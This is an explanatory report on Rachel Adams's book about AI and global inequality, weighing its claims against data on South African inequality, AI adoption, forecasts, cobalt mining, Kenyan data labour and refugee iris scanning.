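# Rachel Adams's The New Empire of AI and its argument about global inequality

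## The author, the book and its reception

*The New Empire of AI: The Future of Global Inequality* (2024) is a book by Rachel Adams about artificial intelligence (AI) and the gap between rich and poor countries. Adams is a researcher in Cape Town and the founder of the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African policy institute. She argues that AI rests on the unequal order that European empires left behind and is making it more unequal.

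Adams uses the term "majority world" for what others call the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere, where most people live. The Global North is the richer, industrialised countries. She uses "AI divide" to mean the gap between the countries that own, shape and profit from AI and those that do not.

### From human rights to AI policy

Adams came to AI from human rights. She holds degrees in English literature, international human rights law and philosophy, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Rachel Adams, PhD*. In the Conflict Tipping podcast's *The New Empire of AI with Dr Rachel Adams* (2024), she describes how she moved to AI after a doctorate on transparency and surveillance. In the book's first chapter, she recalls a chief executive asking a room of social scientists what AI was, some months after the World Economic Forum's January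 2016 meeting at Davos. Adams was then working on people's rights to speak, to know and to keep their choices private. She writes that to many in the room, AI seemed far removed from food security, decent housing and violence against women.

She later founded the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research and training programme whose second phase she leads with Fola Adeleke, according to AI4D's *Rachel Adams*. In early 2024 the two set up the Global Center on AI Governance, which now runs the Observatory. The Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists short courses with the universities of Cape Town and Pretoria, assessments for UNESCO of nine African countries' readiness for AI, and the Global Index on Responsible AI. The index covers 138 countries and measures their commitments against human-rights benchmarks, whereas other rankings measure investment and innovation.

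Adams also helped to draft the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, though accounts of her role differ in emphasis. Her own institute, the Global Center on AI Governance, calls her "one of the lead drafters" in its biography of her, and its *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024) credits her and a colleague, Ayantola Alayande, with deep involvement in the drafting and consultation. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) lists her among many contributors, alongside people from the African Development Bank, the UN Economic Commission for Africa and UNESCO.

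Adams writes about AI policy as someone who helps make it, sometimes from inside the institutions she criticises. The book's first chapter opens at Davos, where Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, announces a "Fourth Industrial Revolution". ECOSOC's *Ms. Rachel Adams*, a United Nations biography, lists the Forum among the bodies she advises. The Center's funded projects include a study of AI in Africa for Meta, one of the companies she holds responsible in the same chapter for AI's direction. These ties don't count against her argument, but they may help explain why she proposes regulation and public investment rather than refusing the technology.

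### The argument, and where the book makes it

Polity Press released *The New Empire of AI* as an e-book on 5 November 2024. Booksellers listed the British hardback for later that month, the American hardback for January 2025 and a paperback for January 2026. The audiobook came out on 11 February 2025. Library records give the imprint year as 2025, so some writers cite the book under that date and others under 2024.

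Adams's argument begins with colonial history. At the book's Cape Town launch, she said that European colonialism had deliberately produced a deeply unequal world, according to EthicsLab's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), an account by the University of Cape Town group that co-hosted the event. The book covers this history in its introduction, which has sections headed "Empire's Inequalities" and "Empire, Old and New".

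AI then built on that inequality through what Adams calls extraction, in which companies take minerals, labour or data from a place and earn most of the value elsewhere. Chapter 3, "The Material World of AI", covers the physical supply chain. Chapter 4, "The New Division of Labour", covers workers, including those who do data work, meaning people paid to label, sort or check the material that trains and runs AI systems. Chapter 5, "Fit for What Purpose?", and Chapter 6, "One Language to Rule Them All", are about whom the finished products suit, with sections on topics ranging from biometric identification to languages at the margins.

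The owners of the technology gain most. In chapter 1, "A New World Order", Adams writes that profit drives AI's development, whatever its promoters say about benefiting humanity, and she names Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Alibaba as the firms guiding it. States are also competing in an arms race, and she places China at its centre. Governments of the majority world hurried to join in. South Africa appointed a presidential commission, and Adams remarks that inequality there has since risen, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything).

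Chapter 2, "The Cost of AI", covers the economics of the divide, which Adams summarised in *AI Is Bad News for the Global South* (2024), a *Foreign Policy* essay published a month after the e-book. She argues that countries that build AI, or can readily fit it into their industries, will grow faster than others. By her figures, only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, and developers there need at least twice the effort to make models trained mostly on English text work for local users. Meanwhile, automation undercuts the cheap labour that once led rich countries to send work abroad, and the work returns to them. This last effect is the harsher one, because losing offshored jobs leaves a country with less than it had, while adopting AI slowly only means that it gains less than its neighbours. Adams does mention promising uses, such as a Tanzanian researcher's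 app that advises farmers on crop diseases and markets, but judges them still limited in scale.

*The New Empire of AI* argues that the widening gap harms rich countries too, and its coda has a section called "This Will Affect Us All". The publisher's summary lists more migration as opportunity concentrates in wealthy nations, political instability and populism, and climate-related disasters, to which the AI industry contributes by overlooking its environmental effects.

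These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a reader can accept some without the rest. An industry may be built on injustice and still spread its benefits widely if its products become cheap and useful enough. The history explains where the inequality came from, but showing whether AI adds to it requires evidence about incomes, jobs and adoption. The claims about migration and populism are the furthest from being proven, because they also require evidence that poorer prospects lead people to move and that this migration changes how others vote.

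### What "empire" means

Adams uses "empire" to mean a system of unequal power that draws value from dependent places, now through data, computing and infrastructure instead of conquered territory. EthicsLab gives the fullest account of which parts of this system she considers old and which new.

Poorer countries supply the raw materials for AI and then rely on cloud services that others own, which continues older patterns of extraction and dependency. Colonial officials governed by sorting people into racial and bureaucratic categories, and algorithms now sort people into groups that shape their economic and political standing. In chapter 1, Adams gives the example of borders, where states use AI to deny certain people entry. Empire always relied to some degree on an alliance between states and companies, and that alliance continues. AI is also presented as a force for good, much as empire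 was presented as a civilising mission.

The power of AI is new in that it needs no territory. It works at a distance, through computation, and influences how people decide, feel and deal with one another in daily life. It also creates new divisions between those who control computing power, training data and algorithms and those who must ask for access.

AI's likeness to colonial empire is strong on extraction and dependency and weaker on intent and force. Adams holds that colonial inequality was deliberate, but in chapter 1 she attributes AI's inequality to firms pursuing profit and countries falling behind when they cannot keep pace. Neither requires anyone to want poor countries to stay poor. Governments can also refuse a cloud provider in a way that colonies could not refuse an army, and EthicsLab itself points to jurisdictions that now protect data as a national resource instead of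 letting it flow freely abroad. Refusal may still be expensive when a handful of firms own most of the computing. This is real power, but whether "empire" is the best word for it depends on how much weight one gives to the violence of colonial rule.

Adams also connects the struggle between the United States and China to warnings about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Such warnings usually concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In this report, the frontier-risk framing is the view that AI governance should prioritise severe dangers from those models, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of human control.

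### The way out

Adams reserves her remedies for chapter 7, "The Way Out", which takes up about 24 of the book's roughly 180 pages of text. She divides it into "The Limits and New Horizons of AI Ethics", "What Governments and Governance Should Do" and "A Different Kind of Leader". According to the publisher's summary, the aim is to halt AI's present course, change the incentives behind it, and decentralise its production and use away from wealthy nations. Asked about policy on the Conflict Tipping podcast, she spoke of international regulation, capacity-building in the majority world and stronger oversight bodies.

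Adams is far more specific in *AI in Africa* (2025), an article she wrote for The Conversation ten months after the book came out. Its proposals may therefore go beyond those of chapter 7. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and only about 5% of its AI specialists have enough computing and other resources for advanced work. Adams wants African governments to seek money for regional data centres and clusters of AI chips, and to pool them across borders, as European countries did when they put over US$8 billion into a joint computing programme. She also calls for national data-protection laws and regional data commons, which are shared stores of data under common rules. Her model is the Lacuna Fund, which has helped African researchers build more than 75 open datasets on subjects such as crops, health and under-served languages.

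Adams calls for investment in datasets, models and speech tools for African languages. She cites Zuzi, a Cape Town non-profit's chatbot that uses several South African languages to tell survivors of gender-based violence about their rights and the services open to them. She wants AI in school and university curricula and in vocational training. She also proposes an African AI safety institute, compulsory safety and ethics audits for high-risk systems, and African participation in the bodies that set global standards.

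Most of this would build African capacity, which is worth having whether or not the talk of empire is right. Little of it would change what Amazon or Alphabet earns from AI, although Adams blames the profit motive in chapter 1. One of her proposals would address the source of the power, if that source is ownership of computing. In UN Geneva's podcast conversation *AI x Multilateralism*, she argues for treating AI infrastructure as a global commons, a resource for everyone instead of a private asset. This would also be the hardest proposal to carry out, because the present owners, or the states that host them, would have to give something up.

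### Earlier work, and a book with a similar name

Scholars were making the comparison with colonialism well before 2024. In 2019, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias wrote of "data colonialism", the extraction of data from the traces that people's lives leave behind. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac extended the idea in *Decolonial AI* (2020), using "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways algorithms affect the allocation of resources, political behaviour and existing discrimination. They also listed traps for this kind of theory, including grand historical narratives of injustice and speaking on behalf of the oppressed. Adams's book risks the first of these because it covers the history from European empire to chatbots in a short space. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024), from the summer before Adams's book, uses the term "AI colonialism" for the extraction of both data and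 natural resources, and draws on the philosopher Achille Mbembe.

In *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?* (2021), an article in *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*, Adams criticises AI ethics, which she treats as itself a colonial way of reasoning, and the use of AI to divide people along racial lines. Both criticisms return in the book, in the chapter on remedies and in the account of classification. Adams changed the scale of her inquiry between 2021 and 2024, moving from chiefly asking who counts as human to asking which countries get rich.

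Readers easily confuse Adams's book with Karen Hao's *Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* (2025). Hao, a technology journalist, had written a series on AI colonialism in 2022 and told C-VILLE, in *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, that she wanted to explore the idea further. In MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), she acknowledged that equating AI too closely with colonialism would diminish the depth of past trauma. Like Adams's book, Hao's compares AI companies with colonial empires and warns of growing global inequality, according to New Books Network's *Karen Hao, "Empire of AI"*. But Hao reports from inside the industry, focusing on OpenAI, whereas Adams writes about countries' standing and the policies open to them.

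### Reception

Hao's book received more attention than Adams's. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor and former White House official, reviewed it for the *New York Times*, and *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes his review at the start of an interview with Hao. Adams's book has had few independent reviews. *The Parliament Magazine* ran one, and the publisher reprints a sentence from it that restates Adams's thesis without testing it, describing AI as "a new empire in the making" that could trap poorer societies in exploitation and poverty. No scholarly journal appears to have reviewed the book, though Adams's 2021 article has 38 citations in the Web of Science database.

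The other praise on the publisher's page for *The New Empire of AI* consists of endorsements, which publishers gather to help sell a book. The endorsers are the novelist Chen Qiufan, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, and Urvashi Aneja, the founding director of Digital Futures Lab. Marivate commends Adams for putting present discontents in historical context, and Chen commends her for weaving together history, economics and ethics.

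The Cape Town launch in March 2025 was also friendly. EthicsLab hosted it with the university's AI initiative and vice-chancellor, Mosa Moshabela. Adams is an honorary research associate of the lab, which also runs a course with her institute, so its admiration for her "stark analysis" carries little weight as a review. EthicsLab's account is more useful for its list of what should come next: evidence of how AI is shaping power and inequality now, criticism of it, and concrete policy proposals.

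## South Africa and the division of AI's economic gains

South Africa's government took up AI early and eagerly. In Adams's telling, Cyril Ramaphosa, then deputy president, attended Schwab's Davos meeting in January 2016 and came home intent on bringing the idea of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" into national policy. He became president in 2018 and set up a commission on AI and related technologies, hoping these technologies would bring inclusive growth to one of the world's most unequal countries. Since then, Adams writes, the country's Gini coefficient "has in fact risen", and the revolution has so far failed to deliver what was promised. She presents South Africa's experience as typical of the majority world.

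### What the commission was

Official records differ from this account in some details. The South African Government's *President Jacob Zuma concludes successful programme at 2016 World Economic Forum* (2016) lists Zuma as leader of a delegation that included seven ministers and the central bank governor, but does not list Ramaphosa. The list may be incomplete. According to The Presidency (2017), Ramaphosa led the delegation a year later, when "preparing for the fourth industrial revolution" was one of the forum's five themes. Adams may therefore have merged the two meetings.

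The commission also came later than 2018, the date the book gives. The communications minister called for nominations in December 2018, and Ramaphosa announced the commission to Parliament in February 2019, as ITWeb's *South Africa's Ramaphosa appoints 4IR commission* (2019) records. He named its 30 members in April. The main point, that Ramaphosa embraced the idea, still holds, but the dates matter for any comparison of inequality before and after the commission.

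The commission had little power. Its task was to identify policies and plans that would make South Africa a "competitive global player", according to the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa appoints Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution*. A critic pointed out to ITWeb at the time that its terms of reference required only two meetings a year.

South Africa still has no final national AI policy. The Cabinet approved a draft for public comment in March 2026, but the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Schutters reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026) that Malatsi has since promised a new draft by March 2027.

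### Whether inequality rose

Statistics South Africa (Stats SA), the national statistics agency, measures inequality through large household surveys. The last survey before the commission covered 2015, and the first one after it covered 2023. Between those years, the Gini coefficient for income per person fell from 0.656 to 0.635, according to Stats SA's *Poverty Trends in South Africa* (2025). This was the lowest figure in a series that began at 0.720 in 2006. The coefficient for spending fell from 0.596 to 0.541, and the poorest 40% of people raised their share of income from 5.0% to 6.8%. South Africa is still extremely unequal, and the top tenth receives just over half of all household income.

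Adams couldn't have known the 2023 results, which Stats SA first released in January 2025, two months after the e-book came out. Her statement could still be true, because Stats SA ran no comparable survey for eight years, and the Gini coefficient may have dropped below 0.635 by 2018 and then climbed back. A drop of that size in three years is possible, since the coefficient fell by more between 2006 and 2009. But the surveys contain no sign of a later rise.

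The 2023 survey may also make South Africa look more equal than it is. Only 81.9% of households responded, and Stats SA warns that response was especially poor among high-income households in Gauteng, the province with over a third of the country's household spending. The government also introduced a special grant during the Covid-19 pandemic, which supported the incomes of poor households. Any resulting fall in inequality would be real but unrelated to AI. The best official evidence therefore goes against the book's claim but doesn't quite disprove it.

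South Africa had no national AI policy in 2023, so even a proven rise would not show that such a policy had failed. Nor would it show that AI had caused the rise. The survey's fieldwork ran from November 2022 to November 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the first month of it, so the incomes that households reported can hardly reflect the spread of generative AI. To blame AI, a researcher would need to estimate what would have happened without it, perhaps by comparing industries that adopted it early with similar ones that adopted it late. Without a similar estimate, no one can credit the commission with the fall either.

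The Gini claim also has little bearing on the book's main thesis. A national Gini coefficient measures inequality within one country, whereas Adams argues that AI widens the gap between countries. South Africa could become more equal at home while falling further behind the United States.

### PwC's forecast, worked through

In a December 2024 essay for *Foreign Policy*, Adams illustrates the gap between countries with a 2017 estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. She notes that China, North America and Europe would receive 84% of this gain, while only 8% would go to a group that PwC calls "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets".

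These shares are accurate, but they don't show whether the gap widens. A region may receive a small share of the gains because it has few people or because it was already poor. PwC's *Sizing the prize* gives the gains in dollars and as a percentage of each region's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year. It doesn't give populations, but round figures of 400 million for North America, 1.4 billion for China and 5 billion for the last group are close enough to estimate the gain per person.

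| Region | Gain in 2030 | Gain per person | Gain as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $3.7 trillion | about $9,250 | 14.5% |
| China | $7.0 trillion | about $5,000 | 26.1% |
| Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets | $1.2 trillion | about $240 | 5.6% |

The average North American would gain almost 40 times as much as the average person in the last group, but most of that difference reflects existing inequality. PwC's figures imply that without AI, output per person in 2030 would be about $64,000 in North America and $4,300 in the last group, a ratio of roughly 15 to 1. If AI raised output by 5.6% in both places, North Americans would gain about $3,600 each and people in the last group about $240, a 15-fold difference, without changing the ratio of output per person.

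The gain is 14.5% of GDP for North America and 5.6% for the last group, so the ratio between their outputs per person grows by about 8% (1.145 ÷ 1.056 ≈ 1.08), from roughly 15 to roughly 16. The populations cancel out, so errors in the round figures don't affect that 8%. PwC's forecast therefore supports Adams, but the ratio grows far less than either the gain per person or the 84% suggests.

The forecast also complicates Adams's account, because China gains the most in relative terms and closes part of its gap with North America. She groups China with North America and Europe, which makes the forecast look like a division between rich and poor, even though China was itself poor within living memory.

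The forecast is weak evidence. PwC published it five years before ChatGPT's release and described it as the potential "size of the economic prize", not a prediction of growth. PwC also expected developing countries to gain less because it assumed they would adopt AI more slowly, so using the forecast to show that poor countries will fall behind is partly circular.

A newer forecast has similar limits. PwC's *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) puts the gain by 2035 at 15 points if all goes well, 8 points with less trust and cooperation, and 1 point in a pessimistic scenario. Malinga's *AI adoption to enable African businesses to unlock growth* (2025) reports that the same research gives 4.9 points for Africa. If that figure belongs to the 15-point scenario, Africa's output would fall about 9% relative to the world's. The global scenarios differ by 14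 points, more than the roughly 10-point gap between Africa and the world in that case.

### Internet access and language

Adams gives four reasons why poorer countries will gain less from AI. Two of them, poor internet access and models trained mainly on English, concern whether people can use AI at all. She adds that African women are 32% less likely than men to use mobile internet, and that the models' answers are often useless, inaccurate or biased for people outside the West.

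Microsoft publishes the broadest figures on who uses AI. It estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in a given period, using anonymised data from its own software and adjusting for differences in devices and internet access. Many people in poorer countries go online only on phones, where Microsoft's software is less common, so its estimates for those countries depend more on the adjustments.

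The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and the early 2026 figures come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The most recent figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's September report.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
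| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide in AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the year, so the ratio hardly changed. The South is neither catching up nor falling rapidly behind. By mid-2026 it had still not reached the North's level from the first half of 2025.

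AI use varies widely between countries. In South Africa, 23.1% of working-age people used AI in early 2026, above the world average of 17.8%, and the country ranked 46th of 147 economies, according to IT-Online. In some of the least developed countries, the figure was below 10% in 2025. The United States is home to most of the major AI companies but ranked only 21st in mid-2026, with 33.0%, less than half the rate in the United Arab Emirates. Adams's "AI divide" covers two distinct inequalities, in who owns AI and in who uses it.

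The evidence on access supports her. Bika's *2bn still offline as AI era takes off* (2026) reported in November that about 2 billion people are still offline. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly 4 billion people, half the world, lack the electricity, connectivity or computing needed to use AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak skills, management and institutions to the list of obstacles. Most of these obstacles are older than AI and would hold back almost any modern industry, so AI did not create this part of the divide. It widens the gap only to the extent that it makes lacking electricity and connectivity a greater disadvantage.

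Language is a separate barrier to using AI. After adjusting for GDP and internet access, Microsoft found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, still use AI less. Models also perform worse in these languages. *AfroBench* (Ojo et al., 2025) compared models on 15 tasks across 64 African languages and found large gaps between those languages and English on most tasks. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the gaps may have narrowed.

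Asia shows that the language barrier can be lowered. South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest gains in AI adoption in early 2026, and Microsoft attributes Asia's faster adoption partly to better model performance in Asian languages. But these countries are also large markets with plenty of text to train on. Companies have far less to gain from improving their models in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, and Adams's point about the profit motive is most convincing here. If companies won't pay for this work, governments and donors will have to, as she proposes.

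### Growth in the wrong sectors, and jobs that go home

Adams's other two reasons concern work. The first is that the consultancy McKinsey expected generative AI to help most in high technology, banking and retail, and least in agriculture, Africa's largest sector. Adams acknowledges that McKinsey made this estimate before much was known about AI in farming. The second is the return of offshored work to rich countries.

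These two arguments partly offset each other. A country where most people farm has little to gain from software that drafts reports, but it also has few report-writing jobs to lose. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek and colleagues, 2025), a study for the International Labour Organization, estimated that 34% of workers in high-income countries are in occupations where generative AI could do at least some of the tasks, compared with 11% in low-income countries. These figures measure exposure, which can lead to higher productivity as easily as to dismissal. Even so, they suggest that the poorest countries are more likely to miss out on gains than to suffer mass job losses.

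Countries in the middle, such as India and the Philippines, have the most to fear because they earn money from call centres and office work for foreign clients. Adams states as a fact that work is already returning from such places, but she supports this with a World Bank estimate that generative AI could fully automate up to 5% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean. That estimate includes jobs that serve local customers, and it doesn't measure where the work goes. Showing that offshored work is returning would require evidence that employment or export earnings had fallen in the outsourcing industries and that their clients had switched to AI. Of her four mechanisms, the return of offshored work would do the most damage, but it has the least evidence.

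"Going home" may also be the wrong description. If a bank replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, few of the jobs reappear in London or New York. The bank keeps some of the money it spent on wages and pays the rest to its AI suppliers, which fits Adams's argument about ownership better than her one about onshoring.

### Cheaper models and field trials

The first argument against Adams is that AI is quickly getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about $300 to have a model answer a thousand questions from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy. Less than 18 months later, the same accuracy cost 40 cents. A clinic or school that couldn't have paid the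 earlier price can probably afford it now.

Chinese companies have also released strong models that anyone may download and adapt. *The Record* reported in November 2026 that American firms were adopting them because they were cheap and easy to customise. Developers in Lagos or Nairobi can use the same models and retrain them on local languages without a foreign company's permission. This weakens Adams's claim that poorer countries must depend on whoever owns the technology, although someone still has to supply the chips and electricity. The World Bank similarly recommends that developing countries adapt affordable "small AI", built for particular tasks, to local languages and needs, and leave frontier models to others.

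Low prices help with some of the four problems more than others. They make it cheaper to adapt a model to an African language or to a farmer's questions, but they don't help someone without electricity, and they give employers more reason to replace offshore workers with AI. They also don't spread ownership of AI. Private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 alone, according to CSIS's *An Open Door*.

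Field trials give the strongest reason for optimism. De Simone and colleagues' World Bank study, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), randomly assigned secondary-school students in Nigeria to a six-week after-school programme in which they practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to those of students outside the programme, a large effect for six weeks of teaching. The other students had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours and not from the AI.

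*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes, and others did not. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

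Both trials took place in cities, in English, and with computers and internet connections already in place. They show that AI can be useful in poorer countries once someone has removed the barriers that Adams describes, which makes those barriers more important. The trials also compare results with and without AI in the same country, while her thesis compares the progress of poorer countries with that of richer ones. AI could help Nigerian students learn more English and Kenyan clinicians make fewer mistakes, but the gap between countries would still widen if AI raised output in Europe and North America by a larger percentage.

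## Minerals, labour and data from poorer countries

After discussing what poorer countries get from AI, *The New Empire of AI* examines what they contribute to it in chapters 3 to 5. On the Conflict Tipping podcast, Adams compared AI's supply chains with colonial extraction and discussed their harm to people, from data labelling to electronic waste. Congolese cobalt is the best-known example, but Kenyan data work is much more closely connected to AI.

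### Cobalt from the Democratic Republic of Congo

Adams calls one section of chapter 3 "The Battle for the Heart of Darkness", which recalls Joseph Conrad's novella about the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium. In *Opening Remarks*, at the Institute for Advanced Study, the sociologist Alondra Nelson (2025) spoke of the geopolitics connecting data centres in Virginia to Congolese cobalt mines. The Democratic Republic of Congo produced 73% of the world's mined cobalt in 2025, according to the *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) from the Cobalt Institute, the industry's trade body.

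Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and personal devices, and the Institute gives no separate figure for AI.

| Use in 2025 | Cobalt, tonnes | Share of demand | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | 113,000 | 41% | Very little |
| Phones, laptops and other portables | 93,000 | 34% | AI is one reason for larger batteries |
| Superalloys | 20,000 | 7% | Some go into gas turbines that power data centres |
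| Stationary batteries | 6,200 | 2% | Some serve data centres |
| Everything else | about 44,000 | 16% | Very little |

These figures put a rough upper limit of about 5% on data centres' share of cobalt demand. Aircraft use about 11,500 tonnes of the cobalt in superalloys, which leaves 8,500 tonnes for gas turbines and other machinery. The limit assumes that data centres accounted for all of that remainder and for every stationary battery. Their true share must be far lower, because ordinary power stations and electricity grids use the same equipment. Counting phones and laptops would raise the figure, but people bought those devices long before they could run a chatbot.

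Data centres depend more on other minerals than on cobalt. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy and AI* (2025) lists copper, aluminium, silicon, gallium, rare earths and battery minerals. By 2030 data centres may need copper equal to 2% of the world's 2024 demand, and gallium equal to 11%, according to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, which summarises the IEA's forecasts. China refines 95% of the world's gallium. Congolese mines produce cobalt as a by-product of copper, typically one tonne for every ten, so AI probably relies on them more for copper than for cobalt. An argument about Congolese cobalt therefore applies mainly to electric cars and consumer electronics, with AI adding a small amount of demand.

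Foreign companies earn much of the money. CMOC, a Chinese company, mined 39.5% of the world's cobalt in 2025, and a handful of other firms mined nearly all the rest of Congo's large-scale output. Refineries in China produced 79% of the finished metal and chemicals. The Congolese state takes a 10% royalty, which exporters must now pay in advance. Literary Hub's *Inside the Brutal Center of Copper and Cobalt Mining in the Congo* follows one of the people at the bottom, Odilon Kajumba Kilanga, who searched for ore with rudimentary tools in the city of Kolwezi. Diggers like him produced less than 2% of Congo's cobalt at the end of 2024, when low prices had driven many out of the trade.

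### Data work in Kenya

AI companies buy data work specifically to build their products. In late 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya, according to the newsletter essay *On AI, power, and why Africa is building something*. Some described child sexual abuse, torture and murder. Workers read and categorised the snippets so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such material.

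OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total and paid it $12.50 per hour of work, according to Billy Perrigo's 2023 investigation for *Time* magazine. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of that rate. Sama replied that the rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour. Workers told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Everyone he interviewed described psychological harm.

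Doubling every payment under the contracts would have cost OpenAI another $200,000, so low wages on this project contributed almost nothing to the company's later wealth. That weakens the idea that AI's profits depend on cheap Kenyan labour, at least in this case, but it also makes the wages harder to defend, because OpenAI could easily have paid more.

Kenya's main court cases concern Sama's work for another client, Meta. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued both companies in 2022 over working conditions. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. The employment court disagreed in February 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in September 2024. These rulings decided only that the claims could proceed in Kenya, but they make it harder for a foreign company to avoid a lawsuit by hiring through a contractor.

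The work has continued since. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who annotated pornography for eight hours a day and then started a second job, posing as AI sex chatbots in conversations with real people. The Data Labelers Association now campaigns for these workers, who have little bargaining power because recruiters sign up more people than they need. The platform Mindrift celebrated reaching 10,000 members in its online community, but a worker told the Pulitzer Center there was "definitely not enough work for 10,000 people".

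Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, studied similar work in Bangladesh. Over eight months of fieldwork, they interviewed 34 people, observed about 60 hours of training classes and wrote three detailed biographies. Many workers saw online work as a prestigious technology job and a way to rise socially. They learned by renting computers in internet cafés and copying successful sellers' advertisements. They also described low and unreliable pay, and ranking algorithms that hid them from clients after they had been inactive. Some clients made workers sign non-disclosure agreements or threatened legal action against workers who claimed credit for their work. Some workers posed as Americans to get better jobs.

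The study explains well how such work feels and functions, but it can't show how common each experience is. Rahman and Sultana found participants through training centres, charities, social media and referrals, and only 15 of the 34 did data annotation. Many of the others designed graphics or websites, which has little to do with building AI. People who had given up online work were also less likely to take part.

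### Iris scans in exchange for food

Chapter 5 of Adams's book includes a section called "Biometric Empires". One system of this kind is Building Blocks, which the UN World Food Programme runs for Syrian refugees in Jordan. *The biometric assemblage* (Madianou, 2019) describes how it works for Bassam, one of about 100,000 refugees in the country's camps who receive the programme's aid. He gets a text message when his money for food is ready. At the supermarket, a scanner photographs his iris and checks it against a database belonging to the UN refugee agency, UNHCR. If the iris matches, the system releases his aid and records the transaction on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger.

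A hungry refugee can hardly refuse a scan, so consent means little. Biddle notes in *Fleeing war?* that aid agencies sometimes collect such data before they hand out food or medicine. UN agencies and their suppliers, including the company IrisGuard, control the system. Liz, in *IrisGuard, the World Food Programme, and the UN Refugee Agency*, calls this arrangement "technocolonialism" and traces it to 2002, when UNHCR began scanning Afghan refugees returning from Pakistan so that people could not claim aid twice.

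Data of this kind can do serious harm if it reaches the wrong government. UNHCR shared Rohingya refugees' biometric data with Bangladesh, which passed it to Myanmar, the country they had fled, according to Forced Migration Review. The same article reports that researchers have repeatedly found little evidence for the benefits that defenders of biometrics claim, which are less fraud, more efficient aid and a reliable form of identification.

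The Jordanian system is a better example of control than of extraction, because aid agencies use refugees' iris scans to identify them rather than to build a commercial chatbot. Worldcoin is more closely connected to the AI industry, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. The company scanned half a million irises in its "field test" as part of a plan to distinguish people from bots online. TechCentral reports accounts of deception and invasion of privacy during the test. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country.

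Language data fits the extraction argument best, because companies can train models on it and then sell the results to the people who supplied it. The leaders of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, compare this to colonists taking land and trying to sell it back, according to Karen Hao in an interview with the AI Now Institute. Te Hiku built its own speech-recognition tool and refused to give its recordings to large technology companies.

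### Testing the comparison with colonial rule

Calling these supply lines colonial is more than a metaphor if they share the distinctive features of colonial rule. Colonial rulers used threats to make people work or hand over resources, and closed off their other options. Most of the value went abroad, and the colony came to depend on the people who took it.

| Supply line | Coercion | Blocked alternatives | Value captured abroad | Lasting dependency |
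|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong, but Congo has leverage |
| Data work | Weak | Partial | Strong | Moderate |
| Iris scans for aid | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong for refugees |

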